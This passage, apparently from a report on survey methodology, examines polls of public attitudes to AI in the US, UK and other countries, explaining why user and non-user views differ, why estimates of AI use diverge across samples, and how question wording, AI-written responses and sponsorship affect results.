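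Young people's pessimism extends to healthcare and education. Since 2022, they have become more pessimistic about whether AI will improve patients' health, according to *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026). They have also driven a recent rise in concern about AI in education, according to *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026), which is based on a survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026.

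### How concern can persist as use grows

If users are less concerned than non-users, we might expect concern to fall as more people become users. It need not, because people who like AI tend to start using it first. Imagine a town of 100 adults, 30 of whom use chatbots:

| | Concerned users | Concerned non-users | Everyone concerned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 10 of 30 (33%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 52% |
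| Twenty more people start using chatbots | 20 of 50 (40%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 52% |
| Bad news then worries ten more people | 26 of 50 (52%) | 36 of 50 (72%) | 62% |

Half of the 20 new users are concerned, a larger share than among existing users but a smaller share than among the remaining non-users. When they switch groups, concern therefore rises in both groups, although nobody has changed their mind. The bad news then makes six users and four non-users concerned. Users are less concerned than non-users at every stage, but using a chatbot hasn't reassured anyone.

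Concern rose in every age group between 2022 and 2023, which resembles the effect of bad news in this town. From 2024 to 2026, use grew while overall concern stayed the same, which looks more like the arrival of new users. But the town is too simple to explain everything, because concern moved in opposite directions among young and middle-aged Americans, which means many of them must have changed their minds.

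The gap between users and non-users in any survey has two parts:

observed gap = effect of use on users + gap that would exist without any use.

In the UK survey, the observed gap was 18.9 points. The regression adjusted for age, gender, education and politics, but not for whether people already liked technology. If people who became weekly users had been 12 points more positive before they started, using LLMs would have added about seven points. If they had been 25 points more positive, using LLMs would have made them about six points less positive. A single survey can't show which case is correct, as *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) acknowledges in its analysis of Pew Research Center data.

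### Evidence on whether use changes minds

There is good evidence that existing attitudes affect who uses chatbots. Pew Research Center asked 2,502 Americans who don't use chatbots for their reasons. As major reasons, 60% cited lack of interest, 54% concern about their personal information, 45% distrust of the answers, and only 29% not knowing how to use them. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

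Attitudes may matter less to whether people use AI once it seems established. In *Augmenting Coaching with GenAI* (2025), people with favourable general attitudes to AI were more likely to use it, but only if they thought it was having little impact so far. This fits the idea that enthusiasts adopt AI first and others follow for practical reasons, although the study compared different people instead of following the same ones over time.

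There is much less evidence that use itself changes minds. Some staff in the Australian Treasury's Copilot trial turned against the tool after using it, but the trial had no comparison group, and volunteers with high hopes are especially likely to be disappointed. American teachers who use AI weekly are more hopeful than others about its effects on students, but they may have been more hopeful before they started using it.

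Researchers can separate the effect of use from existing attitudes by running an experiment in which they decide who uses the tool. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) came close to this design. For five weeks, one group talked to an AI assistant about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while another group used AI as usual. Both groups answered weekly surveys, including questions about how attached they felt to the assistant and how dependent they were on it. But a person can grow attached to a chatbot and still think AI will be bad for the country, so a similar experiment would also need to ask what people expect AI to do to the country.

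Pew Research Center surveys a standing panel, so it could learn more about whether use changes minds without running an experiment. Among panellists who didn't use chatbots in 2024, it could compare how views changed between those who had started by 2026 and those who hadn't. This would remove any fixed difference in enthusiasm between the two groups, but it wouldn't rule out other causes, such as a new job that both required a chatbot and changed someone's opinion of AI.

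Use may also change some attitudes but not others. A young copywriter who finds that a chatbot writes good copy has reason to trust it more and to worry more about her job. Her survey answers would add to both the rise in trust among users and the rise in concern among young people.

### AI experts and the public

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public. In a Pew Research Center survey covered by *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds*, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI, while 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. Both groups worried about inaccurate information, impersonation and misuse of personal data, but the public worried far more about job losses.

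Some of the experts gave medicine as a reason for hope, but the public is less sure. Yam and colleagues found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. People were divided on whether it would improve patients' health, and about half thought it would harm the relationship between patient and doctor. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding insurance claims.

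Experts' optimism about AI doesn't show that learning about it makes people optimistic. People who expect AI to do mostly harm are unlikely to make a career of building it, and those whose salaries depend on AI have less reason to fear that it will take jobs.

### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries in which a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half were more concerned than excited in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 19% in India and 16% in South Korea, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

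In a newer survey of 37 countries, concern was especially widespread in high-income countries (Silver, Wike and colleagues, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Income can't be the whole explanation, though, since South Korea is rich and was among the least concerned countries in 2025, while Brazil is much poorer and was among the most concerned.

In a separate Gallup survey, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). However, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries. Gallup's results are more positive than Pew Research Center's, probably in large part because the two asked different questions. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot but expects AI to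 destroy jobs could honestly report positive feelings to Gallup and tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited.

In the 25-country survey, women, older people, those with less education and those who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. American women still fit this pattern, but the age gap in the US has narrowed. Americans aged 65 and over were 12 percentage points more likely than those under 30 to be mainly concerned in 2021, and four points more likely in 2026.

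## Why do surveys of the same population disagree?

Enock and Margetts surveyed British adults in December 2025 and found that 93% had used an LLM. The research company Verian polled adults in the same month, and 33% said they never used AI tools (Verian, *Polling Methodological Note*, 2026). Gaps like this are far too large to be due to chance. They arise mostly because surveys reach different people and ask them different questions. They can change a survey's conclusions as well as its percentages.

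### Recalculating a British average

On Enock and Margetts's scale from 0 to 100, opinion leaned slightly towards benefit (56.7), but weekly users, who scored 18.9 points higher than other people, made up 68% of the sample. (Of the 92.7% who had ever used an LLM, 73.4% did so at least weekly, and 0.927 × 0.734 = 0.68.) Other British surveys found far fewer weekly users, including Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a study for the BBC, and the large survey by DSIT:

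| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Any use | Weekly use |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025 | 2,002 UK adults, opt-in | 93% ever | 68% |
| Ipsos | April–May 2025 | 2,000 UK adults aged 16–75, online | 58% ever | 35% |
| Verian | December 2025 | 1,427 adults in Great Britain, probability panel | 66% | 43% |
| DSIT | November 2025–March 2026 | 30,698 people aged 16 and over, random UK addresses | 59% in past three months | 44% |

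We can estimate what the average would have been with a more typical share of weekly users. Let *w* be the share of people who use LLMs weekly and *m* the average score of everyone else. Then

average = *m* + 18.9*w*.

The Oxford sample averages 56.7, and the 68% who use LLMs weekly score 18.9 points higher than the rest. Weekly users therefore average about 62.7, which leans towards benefit, while the others average about 43.8, which leans towards harm. If 35% of the country used LLMs weekly, as Ipsos found, the national average would be about 50.5 (43.8 + 18.9 × 0.35), and the lean towards benefit would almost disappear.

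However, the 35% comes from fieldwork Ipsos did in spring 2025, although the BBC didn't publish the study until February 2026. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use across six countries, including the UK, rose from 18% to 34% in a year. At that pace, Ipsos's figure would have risen by about nine points to 44% by December, almost exactly what Verian and DSIT found. With 44% weekly users, the average comes to 52.2, so about two-thirds of the apparent lean towards benefit came from having so many regular users in the sample.

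This calculation makes two assumptions. The first is that weekly users and everyone else differ by 18.9 points. That figure comes from comparing people alike in age, gender, education and politics, so the unadjusted difference could be somewhat larger or smaller. The second, more important assumption is that people in the sample who don't use LLMs weekly are typical of such people in the country. Fewer than a quarter of them had never tried an LLM, whereas nearly three-quarters of the equivalent group in DSIT's survey had not used generative AI in the past three months. If people who don't use LLMs weekly average 40 nationally instead of 43.8, the national average is 50 and there is no lean. If they average 52, the national average is back to 56.7.

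### Who joins an online panel

The Oxford sample came from Prolific, which gives its members places in studies on a first-come, first-served basis. This favours people who spend a lot of time online. Enock and Margetts say their usage figures are unlikely to represent the UK as a whole.

Part of the gap between the Oxford sample's 93% and DSIT's 59% comes from the definition, because the 93% includes anyone who has "ever used" an LLM, even someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023. Counting only people who used LLMs at least monthly lowers it to about 80%. Weighting by education would close at most five of the remaining 21 points. Graduates made up 59% of the Oxford sample, and DSIT found that 75% of graduates used generative AI, compared with 48% of people with other qualifications and 19% of those with none. A sample with that many graduates, but otherwise like DSIT's, would contain at most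 64% users (0.59 × 0.75 + 0.41 × 0.48). Much of the rest of the gap is probably due to the Oxford participants' interest in computers, which standard weights don't capture.

Opt-in panels also differ from one another. YouGov, whose panellists also sign up, found in December 2025 that 37% of UK adults had not used AI in the past 12 months, a figure much closer to those from the random samples than to Prolific's. Random samples have a weakness too, because most people ignore the invitation. DSIT wrote to a sample of addresses, and about 21% of the adults living there took part. Of the panellists Verian invited, 24% answered over a long weekend. People who like technology may be quicker to answer a web survey about it, whether they signed up to a panel or were selected at random.

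### People whom surveys miss

DSIT offered paper questionnaires, which lets us estimate what an online survey would have missed. About 14% of the people who didn't use generative AI replied on paper, compared with 3% of those who did. Without the paper replies, the share using generative AI would have been roughly 62% instead of 59%, so people who are offline or prefer paper make only a small difference to the national figure.

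The people online polls tend to miss matter much more in surveys about healthcare, because they include some of those who spend the most time in hospital. Only 46% of people aged 85 and over had used the internet in the past three months, and 8% had used generative AI. DSIT also found that 59% of disabled adults could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82% of other adults.

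Even good probability samples have gaps. The panel that Kikuchi and colleagues used represents adults living outside institutions, so it excludes people in nursing homes. The interviews were only in English and Spanish. Enock and Margetts surveyed only adults. Young children can't easily answer a questionnaire about an AI tutor, and their parents' answers may be a poor guide to what the children think. Someone with advanced dementia can't fill in a form about ambient scribes, even though their doctor may rely heavily on the scribe's notes.

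The surveys also largely leave out people in low-income countries. Enock and Margetts cite an estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026, mostly in middle- and high-income countries. The Reuters Institute's six countries were Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. People who live a day's journey from the nearest doctor might accept a chatbot more readily than Americans do, because the alternative may be no advice at all. They might also trust it less if it handles their language badly. An online poll would probably not settle this, because it would mostly reach people in cities with good phones.

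### Answers written by AI

Some people in opt-in surveys click through the questions just to get paid. In a Pew Research Center experiment published in 2024, 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in sample claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. LLMs make this problem worse because they can produce answers that look careful. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an LLM program that took surveys while posing as invented people, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

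Pollsters' usual checks are designed to catch carelessness. KFF removed 39 people from its May 2026 poll for failing at least two of three tests: answering attention questions correctly, leaving no more than 30% of the questions blank, and taking at least a quarter of the average time. Kikuchi and colleagues checked their June survey for people who skipped many questions or always chose the first or last answer, and removed two. An LLM that reads each question and waits a little before answering would pass all these tests.

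AI-written answers distort figures for rare behaviour the most. DSIT found that 3% of generative AI users used it for companionship. Suppose that is the true share, but AI writes 5% of the responses and half of those claim companionship. The survey would then find

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 5.4%,

which is nearly double the truth. If the true share were 50%, the same fake answers would make no difference.

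Recruiting people by post makes it harder for one person to pose as hundreds, because each invitation goes to a real address. But it can't stop a genuine panellist from pasting the questions into ChatGPT. The people most likely to do this are probably heavy AI users, so in a survey about AI, deleting their answers could bias the results in the other direction.

### Three ways to count health users

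American polls from 2026 put the share of adults who ask AI about health at 32%, 29% or 34%. These figures are similar even though the polls measured different things.

KFF's late-winter poll asked about any use in the past year (32%), while its May poll asked how often people used AI for health, and 29% said at least monthly. Pew Research Center asked only the 51% of adults who said they used chatbots about its eight health-related reasons, and 34% of all adults chose at least one.

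| Person | Past year (32%) | At least monthly (29%) | Any of eight reasons (34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a chatbot about her tablets most weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asked about a rash once, eight months ago | Yes, if she remembers | No | Only if she says she still uses chatbots |
| Often reads the AI summary when she searches for symptoms | Probably not | Yes, if she thinks of it as AI | Probably not |

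The first two figures are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that only about 3% of adults used AI for health in the past year but less often than monthly. Yet in May a further 31% told KFF they used it "occasionally", probably because the question about frequency reminded them of queries they would otherwise have forgotten.

KFF's May poll is even harder to reconcile with Pew Research Center's. About 60% of adults told KFF that they used AI for health at least occasionally, but a month later only 51% told Pew that they used chatbots for any purpose. KFF's question began "How often, if at all", which makes use sound normal, and "occasionally" is an easy answer to choose. Pew asked for a yes or no. KFF's question covered "AI tools" as well as chatbots, so some people may have counted AI summaries in search results.

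### Definitions and opinions about the unfamiliar

Definitions of AI can change results even more. In the UK government's *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings*, 73% of 1,189 adults had used AI in the past month, but only 35% had used generative AI. DSIT avoided some of the confusion between the two by asking about each kind of AI separately and leaving voice assistants and robot vacuum cleaners out of its total for generative AI. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, polled 2,015 Americans in October and told them at the start that "AI service" meant consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

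People may still have no opinion about AI after reading a definition of it. In the UK government survey, only 17% said they could explain in detail what AI is. People without an opinion will often answer anyway. In a classic 1978 study, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

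Offering "not sure" as an answer has a similar effect. About three in ten people chose it when Pew Research Center asked about chatbots as emotional support. KFF did not offer it when asking how confident people were that they could tell true from false health information from AI, and only 1% gave no answer. The questions differ, but many of KFF's respondents may have been guessing. The option matters most for uses people have barely heard of, such as AI that assesses welfare claims.

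Answer options can affect results more than the choice of sample. In December 2025, 67% of the Oxford sample trusted LLMs at least somewhat for health information, while only 29% of Verian's sample were very or fairly confident that AI tools produce accurate results. Weekly users' odds of trusting LLMs on health were 3.64 times those of other people, which implies that about 76% of weekly users and 47% of the rest trusted them. If weekly users made up 44% of the sample, the overall figure would fall only from 67% to 60%.

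Most of the 38-point gap must therefore have other causes. Enock and Margetts gave people no middle option, whereas 24% of Verian's respondents chose "neither confident or unconfident". Verian also counted separately the 10% who had heard of none of the AI tools it named. Finally, saying that you trust something "somewhat" is easier than saying that you are "fairly confident" in its accuracy.

### Benefit and concern, together or apart

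DSIT had people choose from a list of AI's benefits and a list of its risks, then score its overall impact on society from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Most people (74%) chose inaccurate information as a risk, and only 3% had no concerns. But when people had to weigh the good and bad together, 58% gave a score between 4 and 7, and the most common score was 5. The public seems worried in its answers about risks but mostly undecided in its overall scores, with more people at the negative extreme (8%) than the positive one (2%).

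A single score doesn't show whether someone has strong mixed feelings or no strong feelings. Subtracting concern from benefit, as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute did, has the same drawback. The distinction matters because a new law on medical privacy might win over someone who sees great benefits and great dangers in LLMs but make no difference to someone who sees little of either.

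Asking about benefits and risks separately reveals mixed feelings, but it also makes it easy for people to agree with every statement. Enock and Margetts asked whether people felt enthusiastic about "possible" benefits and worried about "potential" risks, and hardly anyone can deny that a technology has potential risks. Of those who agreed with each statement, fewer than half agreed strongly.

Forced-choice questions show which feeling is stronger, which is more useful for predicting what people will do when they have to accept or refuse an LLM. Ideally a survey would include both kinds of question, as the Oxford and DSIT surveys did.

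### Who paid for the poll

A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing whom to ask, how to word the questions and which results to publicise. Companies with products to sell paid for some of the highest estimates of professional use, such as Wolters Kluwer's for nurses and Quizlet's for teachers. High figures make a product look established, but the figures may still be correct.

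Sometimes a survey's sponsor mainly wants attention. According to the headline of *Digital Consumer Trends*, by the consultancy Deloitte, over a third of consumers believe that health advice from generative AI is always accurate. The survey found this view among 38% of people who had asked for such advice. This group made up 26% of generative AI users, who were 63% of UK adults, so about 6% of UK adults had asked for health advice and believed it was always accurate.

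Organisations that don't sell AI can also have an interest in survey results. Ipsos found that 78% of people preferred online news written by humans, which suits the BBC because it employs many journalists. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2026) promotes the advantages of the company's own random panel. Those advantages are real, but the headline figure of 69% appears to include the 1% who preferred not to say whether they used AI.

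Publishing the full questionnaire makes such choices easier to spot. KFF and Pew Research Center print the exact wording of the questions they report and mark where they have withheld others for later release.

### Checks for a new poll

1. Look for the fieldwork dates, which may be many months before publication. In 2025, a year was long enough for weekly use to nearly double.
2. Find out how the pollster recruited people, then compare their use of AI with a random sample's. If they use it much more, their attitudes are probably too favourable as well.
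3. Read the exact question. Check whether it says "AI" or "chatbot", what period it covers, and whether people could choose "not sure" or a middle option.
4. Work out whom each percentage describes. If it covers only users, multiply it by the share of people who are users.
5. See whether people could express both hope and worry, or had to choose.
6. Think about who is missing, especially if the service is mainly for them.
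7. Check who paid, and whether the full results are public.
8. Don't treat stated willingness as a forecast. Many patients have reservations about ambient scribes, but very few refuse one when their doctor asks.
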